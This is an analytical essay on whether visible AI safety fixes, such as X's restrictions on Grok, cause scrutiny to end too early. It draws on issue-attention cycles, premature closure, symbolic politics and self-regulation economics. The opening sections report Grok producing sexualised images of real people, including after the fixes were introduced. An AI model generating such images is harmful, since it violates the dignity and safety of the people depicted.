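# Do visible AI safety fixes end public scrutiny too early?

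## The claim, and how it could be tested

When an AI system causes public alarm, the first response is often a measure that outsiders can easily see and understand, such as a ban, a rule that the model must refuse certain requests, or a public promise by the company. In January 2026, for example, the social media company X restricted the AI chatbot Grok after worldwide outrage over its sexualised pictures of real women and some children, and officials generally applauded. After the restrictions, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and it produced sexualised versions in 45 of 55 attempts, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

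A measure of this kind is a visible fix, and the danger that remains after it takes effect is the residual risk. The worry is that alarm leads to a visible fix, which leads people to believe that the risk is settled. That belief then reduces scrutiny, and the residual risk goes unattended. Scrutiny here means the audits, investigations, hearings, reporting and independent research that check a risk and the measures against it. But a first measure may instead keep a problem on the agenda and make a stronger measure easier to pass.

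### What each link needs

Alarm produces a visible fix only if people introduce a safety measure because of the alarm, rather than one already on its way, and the alarmed people notice it. A quiet change to a model's training might reduce the risk just as much without reassuring anyone.

People will believe the fix has settled the risk only if they think it covers more than it does. News coverage can give them that impression. The headline of Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) is much broader than the X statement the article quotes, which concerned "the Grok account" and the editing of pictures of people in revealing clothing.

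Still, English surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic give reason to doubt that visible fixes reassure people. In *The changing nature of worry about COVID-19 among the English public*, Rubin, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 127,000 responses from 73 surveys. The share of people who were very or extremely worried peaked at 64.7% in April 2020 and fell after national restrictions began. But people who agreed that the government was putting the right measures in place were about as worried as people who disagreed. People who perceived more risk were more worried, so worry may have fallen simply because the danger did. The restrictions could still have reassured people, because worried people may also be more likely to approve of strict measures, which would hide a calming effect.

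The belief can reduce scrutiny only if the people who hold it carry out, fund or press for scrutiny. A regulator already conducting a formal investigation may continue whatever the public thinks. But a belief inside one company can be enough to reduce scrutiny. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports, and that in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk, saying its controls were managing it.

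The last link holds only if the remaining risk is large and further scrutiny would have reduced it. If auditors would have found nothing, or had no power to act on what they found, little is lost when they stop.

### Premature closure

Treating a risk as settled while a large part of it remains is called premature closure, a term from the study of diagnostic error in medicine. In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) asked physicians, residents and students to list all of a patient's problems from three case abstracts, and often saw premature closure. In *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986) audited real records and judged the diagnosis unjustified in 24 of 35 cases. Other physicians had accepted these diagnoses without question. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*,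 Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) defined premature closure as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis.

One published medical case resembles the worry about AI policy. *Possible, Probable, Sure, Wrong*, on the American patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, describes a patient whom doctors sent home with a provisional diagnosis of inflamed blood vessels in the central nervous system. Over later visits, the doctors came to treat the diagnosis as certain, both in their own minds and in the chart, and did not reconsider it even when new data contradicted it. A stopgap rule for an AI model could come to be treated as settled in the same way.

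Researchers had mostly inferred premature closure from wrong answers. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, measured it by timing how long students spent reading. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading detail, such as an old prostate cancer in a patient whose real problem was cirrhosis of the liver. When the detail came at the start, average accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11, where 1 is fully correct, and the students spent about 11% less time per word on the case. When it came at the end, accuracy also fell, to 0.17, but reading time did not change significantly. One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers had told the students to work fast and that first impressions are often right. Another, which they accept, is that confirmation bias, in which people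 read on only to verify their first guess, could also save time.

The design applies to public risks better than the numbers do. Evidence of premature closure has to show that people examined the risk less after the early answer, not just that the risk survived. The analogy is also limited because a doctor who stops looking gains nothing from the mistake, whereas a company may profit if others stop looking. And anyone who calls a closure premature years later knows the outcome, which the people who moved on did not.

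### Attention, concern, demand for law and scrutiny

"Interest in AI risk has faded" could refer to any of four things. Attention is how much people, media and legislatures think and talk about a problem at a given time, which researchers measure by counting posts, articles or hearings. Concern is how serious survey respondents say the problem is. Demand for law is people's support for stronger legal measures, and scrutiny is the actual work of checking.

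In 2020, public attention to climate change fell with little or no drop in concern about it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Between roughly those dates, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. But answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly, and answers to the fourth fell by only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that attention in the United States, Italy and China also shifted from climate change to COVID-19, but worry about climate change did not fall.

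Concern does not always persist. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* compared surveys from 2018–2019 and 2022 and found that people saw less health risk in air pollution in 2022. This evidence is weaker because different people answered each time and the survey moved from face-to-face interviews to the internet.

A fall in news coverage of an AI risk is poor evidence that people think somebody has dealt with it. Demand for law can also change separately. A person may rate a risk as very serious and still see no need for a law because the companies seem to be handling it. Scrutiny that has a budget and a legal basis can continue after news coverage, public concern and demand for law have all fallen.

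### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak claim is that a visible fix reduces later scrutiny. The strong claim is that people would have been safer without the fix. People often treat evidence for the weak claim as evidence for the strong one. A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the two claims differ.

Let the risk at the start be 100. A visible fix would remove 20. Without the fix, there is a 60% chance of a later law that removes half the risk, which is 50. The expected risk is then:

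100 − (0.6 × 50) = 70

With the fix, 80 remains. The same law would again remove half, which is now 40, but its chance of passing has changed to some unknown *p*. The expected risk is:

80 − 40*p*

The fix does net harm only if 80 − 40*p* is more than 70, so it would have to cut the chance of the law, *p*, from 60% to less than 25%. If it cuts the chance to 40%, the law loses a third of its prospects and the weak claim is true, but the expected risk is 64, still lower than the 70 people would have faced without the fix. If the fix instead raises *p* to 75%, the expected risk falls to 50.

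The threshold depends heavily on how much the fix does. A measure that removes only 5 does net harm once *p* drops below about 53%, so a slight loss of pressure is enough. A measure that removes 30 or more cannot do net harm in this model, because it already achieves what the law was expected to achieve. A stronger law raises the threshold. If the law would remove 90% of the risk instead of half, a fix that removes 20 does net harm whenever *p* is below about 47%. The strong claim is therefore most plausible where the fix is weak and a strong law was achievable. The model also leaves out time, which generally favours the fix because the fix protects people in the years before any law takes effect.

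Visible safety fixes could do net harm even if they don't prevent a law from passing. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argued that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow its deployment, while problems they can readily understand remain unsolved. Solving these legible problems leads to earlier deployment, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones that leaders do not see. Work on the most legible problems could then have "low or even negative expected value".

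The argument depends on leaders waiting to deploy AI until legible problems are solved, and several commenters on the essay doubted that they do. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI, Grok's developer, about a week after the chatbot's "MechaHitler" incident. If leaders deploy regardless, solving a legible problem doesn't bring deployment forward and is simply a gain. Dai also relayed an objection from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that work on a legible problem, such as the behaviour of today's models, may give people the training they need for a less legible one later.

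### Other reasons why attention falls

If attention drops after a company announces a fix, at least five causes other than the fix could explain the drop, and each would leave different evidence.

Public attention may also fade because people get bored. *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007) followed a million users and thousands of news stories, and found that a single factor for fading novelty was enough to describe how attention grew and decayed. In *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020), the faster-fading part of Twitter's attention to a storm halved in little more than a day. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) found that forgetting slowed about 10 to 11 days after the peak, whatever the kind of event. If boredom is the cause, attention should follow the same curve with or without a fix, and new developments should revive it. For example,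 a political fight over the size of a recovery package kept one hurricane in the news long after the storm. A company that takes two weeks to act will announce its fix when most of the attention would have gone anyway, so a decline after the announcement doesn't by itself show that the fix caused it. To support the claim, attention has to fall faster than the usual curve, starting from the date of the fix.

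Scrutiny may also drop because people learn what they would have to give up for a real solution, a stage in the "issue-attention cycle" described by the political economist Anthony Downs. In that case, the drop should follow news of those sacrifices, and people should still say that the problem is unsolved, whereas reassured people would say that it is under control.

If other news displaces attention, many unrelated topics should lose attention at once. The drop should begin with the new event, not the fix, and attention should at least partly recover when that event passes. If climate change in 2020 is a guide, concern should mostly stay where it was.

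Sometimes attention falls because the problem has shrunk, and separate measures of harm should then fall too. In the English pandemic surveys, Rubin and colleagues found that people aged 60 and over became less worried than younger people from spring 2021. This followed a vaccination campaign that had put older people first, so they had good reason to be less worried. Similarly, if repeated tests of an AI model stop finding failures, it is sensible to move the auditors elsewhere.

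The remaining possibility is a return to normal, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Governments and companies tend to act when a number is unusually high, and an unusually high number is likely to be followed by a lower one whatever anybody does. The classic study, Campbell and Ross's *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), examined a campaign that the state began after an exceptionally deadly year on its roads, when some improvement was likely anyway. An evaluator has to show both that a real change happened and that the measure caused it. The remedies in the Transportation Research Board's *Illustration of Regression to the Mean* include several years of data before and after the measure, and a comparison group.

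Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, give an example that combines both remedies. Monthly road deaths fell in San Diego and Arizona after new driving laws, but showed no comparable change at those dates in El Paso, Texas, which had no new law. An equivalent study for AI would compare two countries that went through the same alarm, only one of which adopted a fix, and count audits and hearings in each for years before and after the fix. If premature closure is real, scrutiny should drop only in the country with the fix. The people who know about the fix should be the most likely to call the risk settled, and tests should show that much of the risk remains.

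### Four questions for every case

Few real cases come with an El Paso. But the same four questions can be put to any of them, old or new:

1. What caused the alarm?
2. What did the fix cover?
3. What did it leave out?
4. What happened to scrutiny afterwards?

Grok's fix followed a flood of sexualised pictures of real people. It covered what Grok posted publicly on X, with further limits in places where such pictures are illegal. This left a large risk, because the chatbot would still make many such images on request. In a second round of tests in late January, the Reuters reporters got sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. Regulators kept investigating after the fix. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, was still investigating X in October 2026, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported, and had moved on to deciding whether the company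 had broken its legal duties. The European Commission's investigation was still pending in early December, in the same week that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

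## Why public attention to a problem rises and falls

The best-known account of how people lose interest in a public problem is Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about American concern for the environment. Downs argued that the public's view of most domestic crises depends less on real conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest followed by boredom. This issue-attention cycle has five stages:

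1. Pre-problem. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people pay no attention. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public finally notices.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, make people suddenly aware of the problem. They are alarmed, but also confident that society can solve it fairly quickly. Political leaders feel strong pressure to agree.
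3. Realising the cost. People gradually learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and major sacrifices, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but millions of people want to drive.
4. Gradual decline of interest. Some people lose heart, some find the problem threatening and avoid thinking about it, and some get bored. Usually a newer issue is taking off at the same time.
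5. Post-problem. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But the agencies and programmes that the government set up at the height of interest nearly always survive, and the problem gets more attention and effort on average than it did before its discovery.

An issue can return to the alarm stage. According to *Changing Homeland Security*, interest in homeland security in the United States had almost reached the final stage, but went back to the alarm stage after the London bombings of 2005.

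### Losing interest without feeling reassured

In Downs's account, interest fades because people see the cost of solving the problem, lose heart, grow bored or turn to something newer, not because they think a fix has worked. The problem is still "largely unresolved" when they stop attending to it, so Downs describes a large residual risk that few people are watching. But people who lose heart know the risk remains, so their loss of interest isn't premature closure, which also requires people to treat the risk as settled.

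Confidence appears earlier in the cycle, when people believe that society can solve the problem, not that it already has. Downs noted that Americans at first expect a technical solution to nearly every problem, so they might readily believe in a visible fix that arrives at this stage. They could mistake it for the solution and never learn what solving the problem would really require. Such premature closure is compatible with the cycle, but Downs did not describe it, and explaining it requires a separate theory of how symbolic action reassures people.

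How to revive interest in a problem depends on why people lost it. News that a fix has failed should alarm people who trusted the fix, but it will have little effect on people who gave up because a solution looked too expensive. They need to hear that a solution has become cheaper.

### Which problems go through the cycle

Downs thought that only some problems follow this course, and that those generally meet three conditions. First, the problem harms a minority, usually under 15% of the population, much more than it harms most people. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Excitement matters because much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment" (Downs, quoted in Simonpoli, 2023).

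Grok's sexualised pictures seem to fit this pattern. Few people are victims, many users and a large company benefit from an image generator with few limits, and the story becomes less dramatic when the pictures stop appearing in public. Catastrophic risk from AI fits badly, because a catastrophe could harm nearly everybody, but the risk harms nobody until one happens.

Because public attention depends on drama, a visible fix can also reduce attention among people who think the problem remains. When the riots ended, or at least television showed less of them, public interest in the problems behind them fell sharply. A fix that stops an AI system's most shocking public outputs could have the same effect. For example, the pictures that Grok still makes in private give journalists much less to show.

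### Concern about pollution after the peak

Polls from the 1970s provide a test of Downs's own example. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review of American surveys up to 1977, reports that 17% of people in 1965 put reducing air and water pollution among the three problems that most needed the government's attention. In April 1970, just after Earth Day, 53% did. Pollution then largely disappeared from the problems people named unprompted, as Downs would have expected. But when Harris pollsters asked directly about air pollution, the share who called it "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in late 1976.

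By then the country had strong new environmental laws, and almost six in ten people believed that it was making progress against pollution, yet concern was growing. This counts against the idea that a fix reliably reassures people, although the published figures do not show whether those who saw the most progress were also the least worried.

The polls also seem to count against Downs's claim that people become discouraged once they see the cost of solving a problem. In 1977, 68% of people preferred higher prices and taxes to more pollution, up from 60% two years earlier. But the answer depended on the sacrifice. When people had to weigh a large cut in pollution against production and jobs, 42% chose production and jobs and only 29% chose the cut.

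Something similar seems to have happened in Britain. *The Countryside in 1980* (Clifford and Lowe, 1980) described how widespread alarm about the environment had diminished while support for the environmental movement remained strong. This split resembles the one Sisco and colleagues found for climate change during COVID-19.

### A test using government agencies

Downs based his idea on impressions rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting how often the US federal government created, abolished or replaced organisations. Peters and Hogwood found 2,071 such changes between March 1933 and July 1982 in the government's official manual, and sorted them by policy area and decade. If political attention comes in waves, the changes should bunch together.

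Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Events were most concentrated for the environment, with 67% in the 1970s and none before the 1960s. They were least concentrated for natural resources, with 29% in the top decade and an earlier peak in the 1930s. In the areas that Peters and Hogwood compared, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs's claim about the final stage.

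The 66% figure is less reliable than the peaks. Peters and Hogwood do not show how they calculated it. They include education, although in their own table it peaks in the last period, so there is no later period to measure. They leave out housing, which peaked in the 1940s. Their periods also differ in length, with the "1930s" covering less than seven years and the "1970s" more than twelve. Dividing their counts by the number of years in each period shows that events per year rose after the peak in defence, international affairs and welfare, but fell in housing (from about 2.3 to 1.5) and transportation (from about 2.2 to 1.8).

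Much of the later activity consisted of replacing existing organisations. In commerce, replacements made up 38% of events in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. One reason, according to Peters and Hogwood, is that governments that do a great deal in a short time make mistakes and later have to build something better. A hasty first measure may therefore be followed by another, at least when the first is an agency that somebody has to run.

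Their main criticism of Downs is that he leaves unclear whether people realise the cost, and begin to lose interest, before or after the government has acted. The costs often become clear only after a law has passed and officials try to carry it out. By then the first surge of interest has produced agencies and programmes, which do not close automatically when people stop caring. If people lose interest before any policy exists, there are no such agencies or programmes to continue the work. A voluntary promise by an AI company may come as early as a new agency would, but it creates no public body with a budget and a legal duty to keep checking.

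Organisational counts are limited evidence about attention because they record changes to the government's structure, not what people were thinking about. Officials can move an office between departments without changing its policy. An agency can also change its policy without being reorganised, as the Army Corps of Engineers did when it took a new approach to the environment. The counts also don't measure how much scrutiny an agency carries out.

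Peters and Hogwood compared the counts with public opinion, using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked what the country's most important problem was. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after. But decades are too coarse to settle the question of order that they had raised against Downs, because a reorganisation eight years after the public lost interest could count as simultaneous.

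### Where officials make the decisions

Downs attributed the decline mainly to people's psychology. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, looked instead at the institutions that handle an issue. They analysed 767 articles about genetically modified crops that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published between 1978 and 2004.

When an administrative agency handles an issue, few groups take part, the arguments are technical, and science and business reporters cover it. If Congress or the White House takes over, more groups join in and argue about ethics and uncertainty, and political reporters start covering the issue. They outnumber science and business reporters and get more space, and a fight over a bill gives them a story with an ending. Coverage grows until the politicians adopt a temporary solution and hand the details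 back to the agencies.

American crop policy mostly stayed with federal agencies. In 1986 the Reagan administration, which feared that Congress would pass a special biotechnology law, issued a framework that created no new regulation and divided responsibility among three existing agencies. In later decisions under the framework, the agencies considered short-term risks to health and the environment, but not long-term uncertainties or social effects. The two newspapers published 31 articles on the subject in 1987, then fewer than 20 a year for most of the 1990s. In those years the Food and Drug Administration approved a genetically modified tomato and milk from cows treated with an engineered hormone, and required no special labels for either.

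In 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Food companies recalled millions of boxes. It later came out that the Environmental Protection Agency had known since 1997 that StarLink was in the human food supply. Coverage reached a record, but only eight articles made the front page that year. Editors mostly gave the story to business and science reporters, and the rules changed little.

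The 1986 framework looks like a modest official measure, and years of weak press scrutiny followed it. There is little sign that it reassured the public, most of whom were hardly following the issue. It kept decisions in places where few reporters go, and low coverage in turn helped scientists and industry keep other groups out. Coverage had also been sparse before 1986, so the framework may have done more to preserve the lack of attention than to cause it.

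### Bursts that leave institutions behind

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a broader theory, punctuated equilibrium, on a similar contrast. A government can attend to only a few issues at a time, so it leaves the rest to small communities of specialists, who change policy slowly. Occasionally an issue spreads beyond the specialists. Newcomers get involved, Congress and the president take it up, and policy changes a lot in a short time. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) stressed in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that the institutions politicians create during these periods remain after the public has moved on.

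Baumgartner and colleagues use American crime policy as their example. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of people who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After 1968 the three measures of attention stopped moving together and specialists went back to handling the issue, but federal spending kept growing. The researchers could not tell which of the three measures had driven the others.

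If a brief public alarm about AI produces a regulator with staff and powers, scrutiny no longer depends on the alarm. This is the strongest theoretical reason to welcome a first safety measure. But lasting institutions can also protect an industry. A small group controlled American policy on civilian nuclear power while people associated nuclear power with progress and expertise. The group lost control when opponents drew attention to the dangers.

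Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, explains how such groups keep outsiders away. At first they may argue that the problem is largely solved and only implementation remains. Later they present the issue as dull, or too technical for anyone else. This is the closest the theory comes to premature closure, although the insiders only need other people to turn their attention elsewhere and don't have to believe the argument themselves.

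A first measure can also make a second more or less likely. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, distinguish positive feedback, in which one change makes the next more likely, from negative feedback, in which a change provokes resistance. They cite Christopher Wlezien's argument that when policy becomes too liberal for the public, opinion turns more conservative, and vice versa, as an example of negative feedback. Demand for AI law might similarly fall after a first rule because people would have part of what they wanted, even if they judged the remaining risk correctly. Or the first rule might increase support for more rules. The outcome depends on how people see the issue and which institutions take it up, and both are hard to predict.

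### Newer measurements of the cycle

Recent quantitative work confirms the shape of the cycle more than Downs's explanation for it. *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (2026) found that coverage surges rapidly and declines gradually. *Junk News Bubbles* (2020) reproduced rises and falls in a model where topics gain attention by being trendy and lose it because the media have room for only a few at once. The model does not include public reassurance or concern about the cost of a solution. An event's severity may also have little effect on how fast attention fades. In *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016), the number of deaths in an air crash had no significant correlation with how fast people lost interest in its Wikipedia article.

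Companies take more public stances on an issue when attention to it peaks. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) examined 40 peaks in news coverage and 38 in Google searches across nine issues, each time using the other eight issues as a comparison. The number of stances jumped in the month of the peak and then gradually fell. Taking a stance is different from promising a safety measure, but if companies time such promises the same way, that is another reason not to assume that a promise caused the fall in attention that followed it.

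*Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) comes closest to directly observing a visible fix within Downs's attention cycle. It used language models to classify news coverage of the 2026 measles outbreak in Bangladesh and matched the coverage to Downs's stages. Reassuring coverage peaked during the vaccination campaign, but threatening coverage replaced it as deaths mounted. The tone kept getting more negative into June even though new cases were falling. The study covered only one outbreak and measured what newspapers printed, not what readers believed. Measles deaths also appear quickly and are easy to count, whereas an AI risk that harmed nobody for years would give reporters no such reason to abandon a reassuring story.

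## Theories of how a visible fix can reduce caution

Downs explained why people stop paying attention to a problem they know is unsolved. Other theories explain how a visible fix could itself reduce the pressure for safety. They differ on who stops pressing for safety and whether those people are making a mistake.

### Symbols that calm the public

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the political scientist Murray Edelman studied why some groups make no demands, which he called quiescence. Writers on politics often explain one group's success by its opponents' apathy, but Edelman objected that apathy is a state of mind and, unlike quiescence, can't be observed. A group may be quiescent because it doesn't care, because it thinks action is futile, as Downs's discouraged citizens do, or because it is satisfied. Edelman was interested in the satisfied groups, which may have received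 resources, such as goods or freedom to act, or only a symbol, meaning a sign that somebody has brought a threat under control.

Edelman later reworked the article as a book chapter, and the economist Arnold Kling quoted its main passages in *a must read* (Econlib, 2010). Edelman contrasted small, organised groups that have precise information and want specific resources with a large, unorganised public that has vague or distorted information and responds to symbols. A new regulatory law can satisfy both. The public hears that the government has dealt with the threat, feels safer and stops making demands. The organised groups keep dealing with the officials who apply the law and get most of what they want. Edelman thought antitrust law, banking controls and public utility regulation were useful to most voters largely as symbols.

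Edelman also made a version of the strong claim, that people would have been safer without the fix. He argued that a law that reassures the public lets organised groups take more than they could have taken without it. One example was the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. According to Edelman, it stressed the duty of public service most in decisions that let fewer owners control an area's stations, or that approved the transfer of licences at inflated prices.

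Edelman predicts that the most widely publicised parts of a law have the least effect on who gets what. The restrictions on Grok partly fit this prediction, since the headline about them was much broader than the fix. But Edelman's theory is about the unorganised public, so it gives no reason to expect a regulator with staff and legal duties to stop looking, and Ofcom kept looking after the restrictions were introduced.

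The theory is hard to test, as an argument among Kling's readers shows. Kling applied it to the new American agency for protecting financial consumers, and expected banks to extract money more efficiently with the reformer Elizabeth Warren there. One reader asked why the banks were then fighting her. Another suggested that they might only be pretending to. If opposing a law and accepting it both count as signs that the law is symbolic, the industry's reaction cannot count against the theory. A fair test requires naming the resource at stake in advance and then checking who ends up with it. For an AI rule, the resource might be the company's freedom to release a model before outsiders have tested it.

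Edelman's psychology is also dated. He held that large numbers of people think in stereotypes and cannot tolerate ambiguous situations, and he relied partly on mid-century studies of the "authoritarian personality". The public may be quiet for better reasons, such as a law that works. Even by Edelman's account, the calm may not last, because he thought people demand more when they compare themselves with others who are only slightly better off. People satisfied by a weak AI rule at home could therefore become dissatisfied if a neighbouring country had a stricter one.

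### Disputes that end while specialists still have doubts

Sociologists of science call the point at which people treat a dispute as settled "closure". *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) describes several ways to reach it. In one, "rhetorical closure", a seemingly decisive experiment or argument settles the dispute mainly for the wider community, without convincing the specialists who know the subject best.

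Their fullest example concerns the shape of the Sun. In 1967 the physicist Robert Dicke reported that the Sun was slightly wider at its equator than from pole to pole. If he was right, Einstein's general theory of relativity might not correctly explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which was considered one of its best-known successes. By 1974 other physicists had published eighteen major theoretical papers challenging him. Henry Hill then made a measurement that contradicted Dicke's, and the scientific press covered it widely. Whenever the question came up after that, people cited Hill's result as proof that Dicke was wrong. Nobody explored the possible loopholes in Hill's experiment, though physicists did look for loopholes in his work on another subject.

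Pinch and Bijker argued that a controversy over a technology can close without anyone solving the problem in the ordinary sense, if the relevant groups of people see it as solved. They quoted an advertisement for the "Facile", a Victorian bicycle, that promised "almost absolute safety". Engineers at the time knew that the bicycle's height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. This example is weaker than the one about the Sun, because Pinch and Bijker called the advertisement an attempt at closure and didn't show that cyclists believed it.

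A controversy can also close because people change their minds about what the problem is. John Dunlop's air-filled tyre was meant to reduce vibration, which sporting cyclists on high-wheeled bicycles did not consider a problem. Many people found it ridiculous, and most engineers disliked it. Then a racing bicycle with air tyres beat all its rivals, and people came to see the tyre as a way to go faster. The same could happen with an AI fix. The restrictions on Grok look much more complete if people start to ask whether it posts sexualised pictures publicly, rather than whether it makes them.

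Rhetorical closure describes how people came to agree, so it isn't necessarily premature. Hill's measurement, for example, could be correct even if nobody checked it properly. To show that a closure was premature, somebody has to measure the remaining risk separately. Pinch and Bijker's account suggests that when a sense of safety is false, specialists are likely to stay worried after the wider community has stopped worrying. A growing gap in concern between the two groups after an AI company announces a fix would therefore be a warning sign.

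The account explains less about who has the power to close a dispute. *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* reports that critics complained the approach underplays class, institutions and economic and political systems, and that Bijker later revised it in response. This matters for AI because the company whose product caused the alarm often also announces the fix and controls access to the model.

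### Companies that restrain themselves to avoid a law

Economists have an explanation in which nobody is fooled. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so a company can prevent a campaign by making a modest improvement that leaves campaigners too little to gain. This is preemption by self-regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, which the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000, modelled it for pollution as a game with three stages:

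1. Companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be nothing.
2. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby, and the result is a law.
3. Companies produce and sell their goods under whatever limits now apply.

The companies think ahead. Before choosing a voluntary cut, they work out how consumers will respond to it.

As an invented example, suppose that each percentage point cut from pollution is worth $1 million to local residents and costs the companies $0.5 million. If the companies do nothing, a $20 million campaign by the residents would produce a law requiring a 60% cut, and the companies would spend $5 million lobbying against it. The residents would campaign, because they would gain $40 million ($60 million from the cut less the $20 million spent). The companies would pay $35 million in total, $30 million for the cut and $5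 million for lobbying.

Now let the companies cut pollution by *v* points first. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, this weakens a later campaign, because further cuts are worth less to consumers and cost companies more. The example keeps both values constant for simplicity, and just assumes that each voluntary point takes 0.8 points off what a campaign would add:

extra cut from a campaign = 60 − 0.8*v*

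A campaign is worthwhile only if this extra cut is worth more than the campaign's $20 million cost. The two are equal when *v* is 50, so the companies cut pollution by 50%, which costs them $25 million instead of $35 million, and no law follows. The residents gain $50 million instead of the $40 million they would have gained by campaigning, but pollution falls by 50% rather than 60%.

The outcome depends heavily on the cost of a campaign (amounts in millions of dollars):

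| Cost of a campaign | What the companies do | Cut in pollution | Residents' net gain | Companies' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fight the law and lose | 60% | 58 | 35 |
| 8 | Cut voluntarily | 65% | 65 | 32.5 |
| 20 | Cut voluntarily | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 40 | Cut voluntarily | 25% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 60 or more | Nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When campaigning is very expensive, the companies face no threat and do nothing. As it becomes cheaper, they have to offer more. When it is very cheap, they would have to cut pollution by 72.5% to prevent a campaign, which costs more than losing the fight. Making campaigns too cheap can therefore hurt both sides, as Maxwell and colleagues also found. In the table, residents gain $65 million when a campaign costs $8 million, but only $58 million when it costs $2 million. Maxwell and colleagues therefore questioned whether governments should pay for consumers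 to take part in politics.

Companies also have to cooperate. Each would prefer its competitors to make the voluntary cuts, since it would then avoid a law without paying for the cuts itself. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies acting separately can still prevent a campaign, but only over a narrower range of campaign costs. They therefore favoured letting companies coordinate their voluntary measures without breaking antitrust law. AI companies would face the same difficulty, because a law prompted by one careless developer would bind all of them.

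### When the bargain is good for society

Maxwell and colleagues found that when companies prevent a campaign for a stronger law by adopting a weaker fix, both they and consumers are better off than if the campaign had gone ahead, because neither side has to pay for lobbying. So preventing a stronger law this way isn't always harmful.

This depends on how much the voluntary cut weakens a later campaign. In the example, each voluntary point reduces what the campaign would add by only 0.8 points, so the total cut under a law would still rise. If each point instead reduced it by 1.2 points, perhaps because legislators welcomed an excuse not to act, the companies would need to cut pollution by only about 33% to prevent a campaign. The residents would gain $33 million instead of $40 million, and would have been better off if the companies had done nothing. A visible fix is therefore more dangerous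 when it makes legislators unwilling to act than when it only leaves them less to do.

In the model, companies also cannot reverse their cuts, for instance because the cuts are built into their machinery, and consumers know exactly how large the cuts are. AI companies' promises often have neither property. A developer can change a refusal policy with an update, and outsiders may be unable to measure how well it works. If residents believe that the companies have cut pollution by 50% when the true figure is 20%, they gain $20 million and never start a campaign that would have left them better off. The residents are then fooled, as in Edelman's theory, and further scrutiny would reveal the true figure. The good outcome depends on people continuing to check after the campaign for a law has stopped.

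People outside the bargain can also lose. Suppose a campaign costs $40 million and each percentage point of pollution reduction is also worth $1 million to people in another region who have no say. Compared with a law, the voluntary deal gains residents $5 million and saves the companies $22.5 million. But the outsiders lose $35 million because pollution falls by 25% rather than 60%, so society as a whole is worse off. If a campaign costs only $20 million, the outsiders lose $10 million and everyone else gains $20 million, so the deal is worthwhile. An AI catastrophe could harm people in countries that had no part in the negotiation, and people not yet born, so the loss to outsiders could be very large.

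Maxwell and colleagues found that, even without outsiders, lobbying produces weaker pollution rules than would be best for society, and that self-regulation can be even further from the best level. Their favourable result for the voluntary deal comes from comparing it with what campaigners could realistically have won, not with an ideal law.

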